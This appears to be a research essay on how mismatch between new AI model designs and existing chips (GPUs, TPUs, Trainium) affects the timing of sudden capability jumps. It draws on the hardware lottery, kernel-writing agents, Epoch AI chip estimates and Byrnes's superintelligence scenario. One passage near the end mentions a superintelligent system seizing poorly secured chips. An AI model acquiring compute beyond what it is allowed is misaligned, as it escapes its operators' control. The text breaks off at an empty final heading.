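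A new design might therefore be better than the transformer because each step depends on the last in a complicated way. Programmers could then make it parallel only by removing what made it better, so some of the serial penalty may be inseparable from the capability, whatever chip the design runs on.

### How new chips can widen the gap

Existing chips keep changing while researchers look for a new design. When chipmakers improve one part of a chip more than another, programs that depend on the less improved part gain less than other programs.

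*Defying Moore*, a study of specialised chips, compared how fast two AI models ran on Nvidia's V100 GPU and its successor, the A100. The newer chip ran BERT, an early transformer, 2.1 times as fast, but DLRM, a recommendation model, only 1.2 times as fast. DLRM therefore lost a factor of about 1.75 relative to BERT in one generation. On the V100, DLRM spent 65% of its time on operations that kept neither the arithmetic units nor the memory connections busy, such as looking up scattered entries in a table. On the A100, this share rose to 84% because the new chip sped up everything else.

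Pedersen and colleagues report a similar trend inside the chips, where the speed gap between matrix units and ordinary ones has grown with every generation. Each of the H100's processing blocks can do 4,096 operations per clock cycle on its matrix units, 16 times the 256 it can do on its ordinary ones.

Programs that aren't neural networks also gain less from new AI chips. Nvidia projects that a four-GPU Rubin system will run simulations of fluids and oil fields three to four times as fast as a system from the older Grace Hopper generation. For AI, it projects up to six times the speed in training and eight times in inference. These are the manufacturer's own projections, and the Rubin GPUs also use more than twice as much power. Still, the projections suggest that a method closer to physical simulation than to a transformer would benefit from new AI chips, though less than transformers do.

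### Missing software

The third loss comes from software. A kernel is a small program that performs an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU or similar chip. Researchers seldom write kernels themselves. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls kernels that other people have already tuned, and a compiler translates the rest. Engineers have tuned the transformer's kernels for years, but an unfamiliar design has to rely on the compiler and on general-purpose kernels, which can be very slow.

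The GPU kernels in *FlashRNN* (Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter, 2024) ran an LSTM up to 50 times as fast as a plain PyTorch version. A GPU keeps data in its fastest memory only while a single kernel is running. An LSTM alternates between a matrix multiplication and simple operations on individual numbers, and compilers have trouble merging the two into one kernel. The plain version therefore starts new kernels for every word and fetches the same matrix from main memory each time. *FlashRNN* includes a kernel that loads the matrix once and keeps it in the fastest memory for the whole text.

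They then trained language models of roughly 165 million weights on eight H100s:

| Model | Training time (hours) | Compared with the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.9 | 1 |
| LSTM split into 12 smaller networks, new kernel | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Single LSTM, new kernel | 9.9 | 3.4 |
| Single LSTM, Nvidia's own kernel | 4.5 | 1.6 |

The LSTM's steps still ran strictly in order, so this is a rare measurement of how much speed a serial design loses after good programmers have optimised it. The loss is a factor of two or three, far less than 50. Nvidia's kernel was faster still, but the resulting model predicted text less well, and Pöppel and colleagues couldn't fully explain the difference. The comparison is with a transformer on the same chip, not with an LSTM on an ideal chip, so it gives only a rough idea of *m*. The LSTMs also predicted text worse than the transformer did, so they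 would have been a poor choice for that job even without the slowdown.

To port a design to a chip, a programmer first writes a slow but correct version, usually in PyTorch. The next version might use Triton, a language that handles many hardware details automatically, and the one after that CUDA, Nvidia's own language, which gives more control. The programmer then uses a profiler to find where the chip is waiting, changes the code and measures again. Training also needs kernels that work backwards through the model, and a large model needs code to divide the work among chips. A team that also wants to use TPUs or Trainium must redo much of this for those chips' compilers.

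AI systems can now do much of this work. In a contest at the MLSys conference in May 2026, teams had to produce fast kernels for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* that coding agents wrote every line of their entries. One task involved the gated delta rule, an alternative to the transformer's usual attention that updates a running state. Their fully autonomous entry won that task, and their entry in which a human chose what the agent should try next came second.

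Kernels are only part of the software. The same group's VibeServe system writes all the software needed to serve a particular model on particular hardware. In tests, it matched the leading software on a mainstream setup and was 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast on unusual ones. This is roughly what we would expect if human programmers had concentrated on common setups, and a new design would be very uncommon.

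Other tests compare AI-written kernels with the output of PyTorch's compiler. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* produced correct kernels for all 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark, and on the 100 simplest its kernels were on average 1.56 times as fast as the compiler's. *AlphaLab* (2026) reports larger speedups of 5.17 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 4.63 times with Anthropic's Opus, but only over the 54 tasks both models solved correctly.

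These agents are better at writing a kernel than at working out how best to organise the calculation. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 26 kernel-writing tasks, with and without an explanation of how an expert would approach each one. The models got 93.1% of the tasks right without the explanation and 98.5% with it. For the three strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, the explanation made the kernels about 1.5 times as fast.

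A truly new design would have no experts to explain it, so agents might lose at least that factor of 1.5 at first. The tasks in D2K-Bench came from familiar kinds of model, and the loss on a less familiar kind could be larger. Still, a laboratory that discovers a new design in 2027 can immediately set thousands of agents to work on its kernels, which the discoverers of the transformer could not do. The software part of *m* should now shrink in weeks or months rather than the years it once took.

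The strongest evidence that software can move from one chip to another comes from frontier models. Techzine reports that Claude Fable 5 runs on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, which have different makers, compilers and memory layouts, so a laboratory can overcome differences in software. But all three chips are built for matrix multiplication, which Claude relies on, so this is weak evidence about how well a design that relies on other operations would run on them.

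### When the gain outweighs the penalty

The slower of the two hardware limits, memory or matrix units, sets a chip's speed, so a chip that is already waiting for memory loses nothing more when its matrix units are also idle. Poor software multiplies the hardware loss, because it keeps a design below whatever speed the hardware allows. A design that loses a factor of three to the hardware and a factor of ten to unfinished kernels starts with an *m* of 30, which falls to three as the kernels improve.

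Whether the design is worth using depends on what it offers in return. The efficiency gain, *g*, is how many times less computation it needs than the current design for the same capability, when each runs on chips that suit it. On existing chips, the new design has 1/*g* as much work to do but does it *m* times more slowly, so:

time on existing chips, compared with the current design = *m* ÷ *g*

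The new design beats the current one only if *g* is greater than *m*, assuming the existing chips suit the current design. If *g* is 20 and *m* is 5, the new design reaches the same capability in a quarter of the time. If *g* is 5 and *m* is 20, it takes four times as long, and a laboratory would do better to stay with transformers until it had other chips.

Sparse networks show how an apparently large gain can vanish. Suppose 90% of a model's weights are zero, scattered at random, and the model works just as well as a full one. It needs only a tenth of the multiplications, so *g* is 10. Rubin's 16-bit matrix units work on whole blocks of numbers and would multiply most of the zeros anyway. The ordinary units could skip the zeros, but they are 31 times slower. If a suitable chip could skip zeros at the speed of Rubin's matrix units, *m* would be 31. On Rubin, the sparse model would run about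 three times more slowly than the full one, and would break even only if about 97% of its weights were zero. This estimate favours the sparse model, because it ignores the extra memory traffic needed to record where the nonzero weights are.

The rule treats the transformer's own mismatch penalty as 1, although a better chip could probably run transformers faster too. If an ideal chip would double the transformer's speed, the new design needs a *g* of only half its *m*. The rule also assumes that a suitable chip does as many operations per second for the new design as for the old, which is unlikely if the new one needs a lot of memory bandwidth. Counting *g* in hours on suitable chips instead of in operations corrects for this.

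Both numbers also vary with the job. An RNN, for example, often trains badly on GPUs but runs well on them, because a model that generates text has to produce its words in order anyway. Such a design would have a much higher *m* for training than for inference. The value of *m* also changes over time. In the example where *m* falls from 30 to three, a design with a *g* of 10 loses to the transformer in the week it is discovered but beats it a few months later on the same chips.

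## How existing chips steer which designs researchers find

A laboratory can compare a new design with the transformer only after someone has thought of it and tested it at a convincing scale. Chips also affect this earlier stage, because researchers test ideas on the machines they have and can mistake a good idea for a bad one if it runs badly on them.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Hooker observes that a new idea needs several things to go right at once, and can fail if just one goes wrong. If researchers lack a suitable machine, their experiments fail and they may blame the idea.

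Her earliest case is the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. He never finished it, partly because he couldn't get parts made precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered its main principles about a century later, when they had the electronics to make them work.

Hooker's main example is the neural network, the family of models that includes the transformer. She dates backpropagation, the method that works out how each weight should change during training, to 1963, and says others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks appeared in 1982, and researchers were training them with backpropagation by 1989. But most of the field did not see deep networks, which have many layers, as promising until about three decades after these ideas were in place.

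Computers of the time relied on CPUs, which handle instructions one after another and fetch data through a narrow connection to memory, so training a deep network on them took impractically long. Neural network researchers were already asking for massively parallel machines in the early 1980s. Engineers built some, but most, including the Connection Machine of 1985, were better suited to programs that manipulate logical statements, then the dominant approach to AI. The field's main programming languages, LISP and Prolog, were also better suited to such programs. A few chips were made for neural networks, but they soon disappeared because they were expensive to revise and had no mass market.

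Neural networks lacked suitable hardware until the 2000s, when researchers found that GPUs, which were made for graphics, happened to suit them too. According to Hooker, a Google system used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats in 2012, and a system from the following year did the same job with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition with neural networks needed both suitable hardware and ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs that did not exist in the 1990s. The CPU, the most general-purpose chip, had held neural networks back until researchers began using a more specialised chip, the GPU. Hooker's best case therefore shows that a mismatch can delay a good design by decades, but it doesn't show that specialised chips make such delays more likely.

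### Why specialisation may narrow the search

Hooker also argues that each generation of specialised chips leaves unusual designs further behind. A new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, so it is worth making only if people will use it for more than about three years. Chipmakers therefore optimise for models that already have commercial uses.

Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. Its unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have done better on suitable chips, and she admits that such questions are hard to settle.

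Thompson and Spanuth (2018) explain in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* why chips became more specialised. For decades, general-purpose processors improved so quickly that few buyers had reason to choose specialised chips. Sales to all kinds of users paid for better processors, which attracted more users. Then progress slowed. According to US government statistics, performance per dollar rose by 48% a year in 2000–2004, 29% in 2004–2008 and 8% in 2008–2013.

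In their model, a buyer chooses between one specialised chip and the series of steadily improving general chips that the same money would buy. If general chips improve by a share λ each year, and the series would last *T* years, the specialised chip does more work in total if

speed-up from specialising ≥ ((1 + λ)^*T* − 1) ÷ (*T* × ln(1 + λ))

The right-hand side is the average speed of the general chips over the *T* years, divided by the speed of the first one. Over ten years, this ratio is about 13 if general chips improve by 48% a year, but only 1.5 if they improve by 8%.

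*T* is shorter if the specialised chip is cheap, and it is cheap if many buyers share the cost of designing it. Thompson and Spanuth assume a design cost of $30 million and a manufacturing cost of $50 per chip. The chip then costs $80 if people buy a million of them and $2,050 if they buy 15,000, compared with $100 for a general chip that lasts four years. These assumptions give the number of chips that buyers must want before specialising pays:

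| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed when general chips improve by 48% a year | Chips needed when they improve by 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

As general chips improve more slowly, users with large markets switch to specialised ones. That leaves fewer buyers to pay for better general chips, so these improve more slowly still and more users leave. Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to split into a "fast lane" of applications with their own chips and a "slow lane" that depends on general ones. The slow lane includes applications that have few users or whose calculations keep changing, and research on unfamiliar AI designs fits both descriptions.

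The table probably makes specialising look easier than it is for such research. A $2,050 specialised chip costs as much as about 20 general chips, which would last 82 years if used one after another. The formula assumes that the specialised chip stays useful for that long, but an experimental AI design could be out of date in two years.

When general chips improve more slowly, researchers also wait longer to test ideas that suit no specialised chip. Thompson and Spanuth cite an Nvidia figure that GPUs train AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough, 35 times as fast as CPUs. Without GPUs, researchers would have had to wait for CPUs to improve. A 35-fold gain in performance per dollar takes nine years if performance per dollar grows 48% a year, and 46 years if it grows 8%.

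Thompson and Spanuth count the GPU as a specialised chip, but it is still flexible, and AI companies' spending now pays for its rapid improvement. An idea that suits GPUs is therefore in the fast lane today, even if it has nothing to do with transformers. More ideas would be in the slow lane if narrower chips displaced the GPU. Prytkova and Vannuccini (2020), in *On the Basis of Brain*, doubt that buyers will give up flexibility easily. They describe two possible outcomes, a new platform chip that serves most users or a market divided among dedicated chips. They also note that chipmakers were already combining old and new kinds of processor in one system.

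### What happened when designs changed

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, mislabelling 16.4% of the pictures compared with 25.8% for the previous year's best program. This new design made a large advance at once on GPUs, chips that manufacturers had built for graphics and already sold by the million.

Data-centre chips designed only for convolutional networks became obsolete when customers moved to transformers and recommendation models, according to xpu.pub's *Etched Sohu Commits Transformers to Silicon*. The article doesn't name the chips, but an experiment in *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023) shows how this can happen.

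Engineers ran the transformer BERT on a typical research design for a convolutional-network chip. Over 99% of BERT's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which the chip did well, using 74% of its capacity during individual multiplications. But it had no circuits for softmax and a few other small steps, so these had to run on a CPU, where they took up 96% of the total time. Overall, the chip used far less than 1% of its capacity.

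The engineers then added circuits for the missing steps, which made the chip 14% larger, and switched to a version of BERT that uses only whole numbers. With both changes, BERT ran 39.6 times as fast. So a design can run about 40 times slower because a chip lacks support for less than 1% of the design's arithmetic. The extra circuits take up little space, but owners of the old chip can't add them. A GPU can run such steps on its programmable units, and GPUs ran transformers as they had run convolutional networks.

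A test of the matrix circuits alone would miss this problem. *OpenGeMM* (2024) presents a research chip that kept its matrix core 82% to 99% busy on both convolutional networks and transformers. That result is encouraging for any future design built on matrix multiplication, but it is little help in estimating how long the other steps would take.

Machine translation is the clearest case of a delay followed by rapid change. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes how statistical systems, which looked up phrases in enormous tables, dominated the field for over a decade. Researchers had added a neural network to such a system in 2006, but this caught on only in 2014. Another design, from 1997, used one network to encode a sentence and another to write the translation. Researchers revived it in 2013 as GPUs became more powerful. Within two years, neural systems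 swept the field's annual contests. Google Translate switched in 2016, and research on the statistical method quickly faded.

This change took years, so it was not a sudden jump as defined earlier, but it does show a backlog of ideas quickly becoming useful once suitable chips were available.

*Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) argues that chipmakers adapted their products only after a new kind of image model had become established, and that researchers seldom considered hardware when they chose a design. That may be true of researchers' intentions, but chips can steer research even when nobody considers them, because a design that runs too slowly on existing chips to train at a large size will rarely become established.

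### Research on alternatives today

In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) of Google DeepMind worries that chips built for transformers could push aside other approaches, such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. He adds that the hardware lottery can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that already work.

Research on alternatives is active, and much of it concerns hybrid models. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains that a hybrid uses full attention, the transformer's usual method, in some layers and linear attention in the rest. Like state-space models, linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary of the text, which uses fewer computing resources for long texts but loses detail. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites many hybrids, including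 Samba, Griffin, Zamba and Falcon-H1.

Leading open-weight models have adopted related ideas. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi-K3 use full attention in only a minority of their layers. The other layers use either linear attention or windowed attention, which is ordinary attention limited to nearby words. The designs the paper names that drop attention altogether, Mamba, Hyena and RWKV, have fewer than 15 billion weights and have shown only limited ability with long texts.

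Some hardware designers have begun to design for linear attention. *SPARE* (2026), which compresses the memory of hybrid models, cites a 2026 design for running linear attention on a reprogrammable chip. Chip companies are also trying a wide range of designs, though some are later dropped. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that no single kind of chip will win, and notes that Tesla wound down its custom Dojo programme in 2025.

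So alternatives are doing well when they stay close to the transformer and to matrix multiplication, as Mamba's developers did when they rebuilt it. Hooker would predict this, but it would also happen if hybrids were simply the best designs anyone had found. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly argues that the transformer's fit with GPUs attracted benchmarks, software and investment, which made it still more dominant, but that this doesn't prove any alternative was better.

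### How small advances could become one large one

If existing chips do steer research, they delay a jump. They may also remove the small steps that would otherwise have spread progress out, because when a design suits existing chips poorly, researchers are more likely to overlook a modest improvement than a great one.

Suppose researchers find a new design every two years, and each needs half as much computation as the one before. If the first needs half as much as the transformer, the fifth needs 1/32 as much. If existing chips suited all five designs, laboratories would switch every two years and progress would be steady.

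Now suppose each of the five designs has a mismatch penalty of ten. Laboratories pass over the first three because their gains of two, four and eight are smaller than the penalty. After the penalty, the fourth beats the transformer by a factor of 1.6 and the fifth by 3.2. Outsiders would see no progress from new designs for six years, then two fairly modest advances.

The mismatch has hidden the early steps, but it has also shrunk the gain from the designs that succeed despite it. A large jump follows only if better software or new chips then reduce the penalty, raising the gain by up to another factor of ten, or if a design happens to suit existing chips. If the fifth design did, its whole gain of 32 would arrive in a single step.

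This assumes that researchers will find the later designs even if nobody uses the earlier ones, which may not be true. In machine translation, the encoding idea from 1997 had to work in practice before researchers added attention to it in 2015 and built the transformer in 2017. If good designs usually build on earlier ones in this way, a mismatch with existing chips that blocks the first design will delay the whole series, and the jump may be no larger when it comes.

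Some researchers are preparing model designs for chips that don't exist yet. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a design called SEAD, in which each part of the model affects only its neighbours. It runs on GPUs as a standard convolutional network, but its inventors also describe it as part of a stock of algorithms for future hardware. As such designs accumulate, a new kind of chip could make more of them useful at once.

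### What small experiments can find

The usual reply is that researchers don't need many chips to recognise a good idea. Saphra and colleagues argue that a more efficient method usually stays more efficient at any size, so a small group can develop it on cheap hardware and a large company can then scale it up.

The transformer itself is a partial exception. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the computation needed to train small transformers and LSTMs to the same accuracy. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to 2017 levels of computation gives the transformer an advantage of about 77 times.

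With a mismatch penalty of ten, the transformer would have taken longer than the LSTM in the first comparison, and a researcher might have dropped it. But at 2017 scale, with the same penalty, it would have been nearly eight times faster than the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some designs could even be worse than existing ones in small tests but better at full size.

Their long-range estimates depend heavily on the trend they measured for the LSTM, and their largest models had fewer than 30 million weights. They also found that the move to the transformer accounted for most of the total gain in language models, and that most other improvements had been small. Progress would be this uneven if existing chips kept researchers from finding modestly better designs, but also if good designs were rare.

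Small experiments did reveal the transformer's growing advantage, though, because Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes and measured the trend. Tests like these are cheap even on very unsuitable chips. These are rough times for training runs on a single H100, assuming that a well-suited design gets 40% of the chip's rated 16-bit speed:

| Operations in the run | Well-suited design | Mismatch penalty of 10 | Mismatch penalty of 1,000 |
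|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16, where the measured trends begin | 25 seconds | 4 minutes | 7 hours |
| 10^19 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10^22, near the 2023 level in the study | 290 days | 8 years | 800 years |

A university group could complete the run in the first row even with a penalty of 1,000. A company with 10,000 H100s could finish the slowest run in the table in about a month, if the work could be divided among them. A mismatch with existing chips is therefore more likely to make the largest companies choose other projects than to stop them from testing a design at 2023 scale. Frontier models today need far more computation, so a large penalty could still rule out a design at that scale.

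Coding agents make the small tests easier still, because they can already write much of the software that an unfamiliar design lacks. A laboratory could have thousands of agents invent unusual designs and test each one at a small size, which would otherwise take far more researchers than any company employs.

The agents would still need chips for their experiments. With a fixed supply, they could run only a tenth as many tests of designs with a mismatch penalty of ten. If the laboratory rewarded quick results, they would increasingly choose designs that suit its chips. The laboratory can correct for this by judging designs in small tests by the number of operations they need instead of the hours they take. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer and the LSTM this way, so a badly matched chip would have slowed their experiments without changing the result.

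## If a new design runs on the chips already installed

A laboratory that finds a much better design may not need new hardware. If the design runs well enough on chips already in data centres, the laboratory can run as many copies as those chips will hold. Steven Byrnes describes an extreme version of this case in *Foom & Doom 1*.

### Byrnes's scenario

Byrnes expects a small group with an obscure, brain-like design to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out far better and faster than people in nearly every field. He guesses that getting from the design's first impressive results to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models automate AI research, the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks the step would take at most about two calendar years and might happen within a single training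 run.

Byrnes expects this because the new, brain-like design would have to work everything out for itself rather than learn mainly by imitation, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. Language models become useful quickly by imitating human writing, but he thinks this limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would look unimpressive for a long time, but once it reached human level, a little more research and training should take it well beyond that.

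Byrnes also expects training to take a thousandth of the computation developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4, from that period, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the new design would need about 2 × 10^22. Ten H100s could do that in two months at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed. Byrnes expects a couple of weeks on about that many chips, so he may have even less computation in mind. He thinks tens of thousands of groups worldwide could do this training.

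A mismatch penalty that he hasn't allowed for would reduce that number. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the two-month run costs about $42,000. A penalty of 10 raises this to $420,000, and a penalty of 1,000 to $42 million. Many companies could pay $42 million, but few university groups could.

Byrnes doubts that anyone would release the early versions. Developers who need so few chips don't need revenue to buy more, and their engineers would achieve more by improving the model than by selling it. He therefore expects superintelligence to arrive in a world much like today's, with enough chips already installed to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems.

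### Whether GPUs would suit a brain-like design

In the comments on the post, a reader asked why GPUs should remain useful, since a very unfamiliar design might need a new kind of chip. Byrnes replied that GPUs wouldn't be ideal but would work well enough after some software work. He pointed out that engineers first designed them for graphics and people already use them for many AI programs that aren't deep neural networks. He expected researchers to do this work early, while the design still looked unimportant, because nobody would sit through a year of training if a few months of programming could shorten it.

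Another commenter agreed that programmers could translate almost any design, even one that mixes neural networks with symbolic logic, into a form that runs efficiently on GPUs or TPUs. But someone would have to think of the translation and carry it out, and if the original form were slow enough, this could take years. A third, more sceptical commenter thought that nobody with only a GPU or two could build anything dangerous, because brains have many long-distance connections, which GPUs simulate poorly.

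The history of recurrent networks suggests that translation can be slow. Researchers published the LSTM in 1997, but the ParaRNN method for training large nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel came only in 2025. Coding agents have since made the programming much faster, but they are worse at reorganising a calculation than at writing kernels for it. A design that lacks only kernels might take weeks to translate, while one that needs a new mathematical method could take much longer. If Byrnes is right that this work comes first, the fast software would be ready before anyone noticed the design, so the delay would postpone the jump without slowing it.

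Some designs may be impossible to translate. Gwern supports the serial scenario by noting that most important problems in scientific computing are highly serial and that deep learning is unusual in dividing so well among chips. Serial training would delay the first copy of a new system much more than later ones. Once training ended, the owner could run separate copies on separate chips, even if each copy ran no faster than before.

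### How many copies the chips could run

The number of copies depends on how many chips of each type exist, how badly each type suits the design, and how much hardware one copy needs:

copies = (*S*₁/*m*₁ + *S*₂/*m*₂ + …) ÷ *n*

*S* is the stock of one type of chip, measured in H100-equivalents, *m* is the mismatch penalty on that type, and *n* is how many H100-class chips a copy would need if those chips suited the design. Chips that cannot run the design, such as Taalas's HC1, add nothing.

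The best public figures for the stock of AI chips come from the research group Epoch AI. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Installation takes time, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The total had tripled during the year, and Epoch expected similar growth in 2026, so today's figure may be about three times as high.

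Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The B300, a recent Nvidia GPU, had come to make up most of the computing capacity Nvidia sold. Epoch AI reports that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, largely because of its own TPUs. A single Amazon campus had Trainium chips with the computing capacity of about half a million H100s.

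The next table divides 16 million H100-equivalents roughly in line with these figures. The split is a guess in round numbers, and the penalties are invented to illustrate one design that suits the chips fairly well and one that suits them very badly.

| Chip type | Stock (H100-equivalents) | Low penalty | Useful stock | High penalty | Useful stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 12 million | 2 | 6 million | 300 | 40,000 |
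| TPUs | 3 million | 3 | 1 million | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Trainium and others | 1 million | 4 | 250,000 | Cannot run it | 0 |
| Total | 16 million | | 7.25 million | | 43,000 |

Dividing the totals by *n* gives the number of copies:

| Suitable H100-class chips needed per copy | Copies with low penalties | Copies with high penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.25 million | 43,000 |
| 100 | 72,500 | 430 |
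| 10,000 | 725 | 4 |

If each copy needs one chip, the installed chips could run 43,000 copies even under the high penalties, far more than the number of researchers at any AI laboratory. If each copy needs 10,000 chips, they could run only 725, even under the low penalties. The number of chips each copy needs may therefore matter more than how well the chips suit a new design.

The penalty of 300 comes from the possibility that a brain-like design would spend most of its time waiting for memory. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Jacob Cannell estimates that a human brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 operations in its first 30 years and moves about as many bytes of data. That is about one operation per byte, while an H100 needs about 295 to stay fully busy. A system that worked this way at human speed would need the arithmetic capacity of roughly 0.1 to 10 H100s, but the memory bandwidth of about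 30 to 3,000. If all 16 million H100-equivalents were actual H100s, they could run between 5,000 and 500,000 copies.

Training would be harder still for a small group. Moving 10^23 to 10^25 bytes in two weeks would take 25,000 to 2.5 million H100s, compared with Byrnes's figure of about ten. Programmers could reduce this number by training on many streams of experience at once, so that each weight fetched serves every stream. This might not work for the finished copies. Byrnes expects the new systems to keep learning as they work, so the copies' weights would diverge and each copy would have to fetch its own.

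It may be impossible to build a chip that feeds such a design at full speed. In that case *m* is smaller than 300 and *n* is larger, but the number of copies stays the same, because it depends only on their product. Byrnes's guess of one gaming GPU per human-level system is an estimate of this product, because gaming GPUs are existing chips. If an H100 does the work of about five gaming GPUs, 16 million H100s could run 80 million copies, and three times as many could run 240 million. His figure of "hundreds of millions" therefore follows fairly directly from his guess about a single copy.

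Ordinary CPUs would add little. A large server CPU without matrix circuits performs perhaps 10 trillion operations per second, about a hundredth of the H100's 16-bit speed, so ten million of them would add less than 1% to the stock. CPUs do better when memory speed is the limit, since an H100 fetches data only about seven times as fast, but ten million would still add less than 10%. They also already run websites and databases, and most data centres connect them too slowly to run one large model across many machines. CPUs would matter most for a design that constantly branched between different next steps, because GPUs handle such work badly.

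Counting chips in H100-equivalents can mislead. Epoch AI converts chips by their top 8-bit speed and warns that their real usefulness depends on the job. By that measure, one Rubin GPU counts as almost nine H100s, but it fetches data only six or seven times as fast as an H100, and its ordinary arithmetic units are only about twice as fast. As newer chips replace older ones, the total in H100-equivalents will therefore grow faster than the computing power useful to a design without much matrix multiplication.

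### Who could use the chips

No laboratory controls all these chips. These are Epoch AI's rough estimates of what the five best-equipped developers were using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Chips in use (million H100-equivalents) | Main types |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A little under 2 | TPUs |
| OpenAI | 1.7 | Nvidia GPUs |
| Anthropic | 1 or more | Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About 1 | Nvidia GPUs |
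| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 | Nvidia GPUs |

Together they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video models, and much else.

With the low penalties and one suitable chip per copy, OpenAI could run about 850,000 copies and Google DeepMind about 630,000. With the high penalties, OpenAI could run about 5,700 and DeepMind about 1,900, although DeepMind has slightly more chips. A company that relies on more specialised chips could therefore benefit less from its own discovery than a competitor does.

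The discoverers could also rent more chips. A few contracts would cover most of the supply, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Companies can rent large blocks quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. But supply was tight, and rental prices had risen by about 30% that year, so the discoverers would have to outbid customers who already had good uses for the chips.

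This complicates Byrnes's picture of tens of thousands of possible builders. A group with ten H100s might train the system, but it would need the cooperation of some very large companies to run a million copies, unless the system stole the computing power. Byrnes takes that possibility seriously and lists poorly secured chips among the resources a superintelligent system could seize.

The leading laboratories may soon have most of the chips anyway. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's capacity and grow a third faster than the total. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. A laboratory that made a discovery at that point could switch its own chips to the new design without negotiating with anyone, but few others would be left to rent.

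### Whether weaker versions would use the chips first

The copies produce a sudden jump only if nobody has put the chips to similar use before. In an online exchange in 2019, one participant argued that somebody would have. For any system that becomes powerful by exploiting an overhang, a slightly worse one, perhaps with somewhat weaker algorithms or less training data, should come a little earlier and exploit the same hardware. The other participant replied that this fails if progress depends on a single insight, because any system built after the insight could use the hardware well when no earlier system could.

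Suppose the useful stock is 7.25 million chips, and each new version of a design needs a tenth as much hardware per copy as the last. If each copy of the first version needs a million chips, the owners can run seven copies. With the next four versions they can run 72, 725, 7,250 and 72,500. At one version every six months, the increase takes two years, and outsiders can watch it happen. If a single insight leads straight to the fifth version, the owners can run 72,500 copies immediately.

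A comment under *Foom & Doom 1* argues for gradual progress. The commenter expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a less efficient system that automates large parts of AI research. People would also get useful results sooner by combining early versions of the new design with language models or training them partly by imitation. AlphaZero also supports Byrnes's view less than it seems to, because computers took many years to get from ordinary human play to the top level in both chess and Go.

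The commenter estimates from the AlphaGo Zero training curves that reaching a strongly superhuman level took 30 to 300 times as much computation as reaching the level of a skilled human player. If the first skilled system needed 10,000 chips, the strongly superhuman one would need between 300,000 and 3 million. None of the five developers had as many as 3 million at the end of 2025. The commenter also expects smaller returns from extra computation once AI matches the best humans in more general work.

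A mismatch changes this gradual path in a way that neither side discusses. With the high penalties in the table, the useful stock is only 43,000 chips. The first two versions in the example need a million chips and 100,000 chips, so nobody could run them. There would be enough chips for four copies of the third version, 43 of the fourth and 430 of the fifth. The penalty therefore removes the earliest warnings, but it also leaves much less hardware for the later versions. The path would start a year later and could still be gradual.

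Byrnes replies to such arguments that slow progress would require a bottleneck that lets a design do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. The commenter suggests that efficiency could be the bottleneck. An early system might need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain to match the best human experts, and researchers would need time to close that gap.

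### How fast algorithms improve

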